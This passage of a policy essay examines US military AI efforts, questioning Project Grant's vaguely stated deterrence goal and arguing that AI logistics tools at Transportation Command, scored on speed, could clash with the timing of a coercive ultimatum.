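The same strategy includes a project aimed at coercion. Project Grant is supposed to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which oversees the project, repeats that sentence on its website without adding a measure of success. The wording is odd for deterrence, which works when the adversary does nothing. If "results" means visible changes in what an adversary does, the software would have little to interpret when a prohibition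 succeeded, and demands would look more productive than they are. The phrase may mean something more modest, such as tracking how an adversary reacts to exercises, but the public documents don't make clear which meaning is intended.

Advising people to keep coercive goals for themselves and leave tasks such as logistics to AI is sensible, but staffs may not follow that advice, and logistics is not fully separate from coercion. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that during the war with Iran, technical experts built dozens of AI prototypes alongside staff at US Transportation Command, which moves American forces around the world. Moving ships is a logistics problem that can be clearly scored, most obviously by speed. But if the ships are there to back an ultimatum, the fastest schedule may use up supplies weeks before the deadline,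 or bring the force within range before the target has had time to answer. The planner would need information about the threat that the movement supports, including when it expires.
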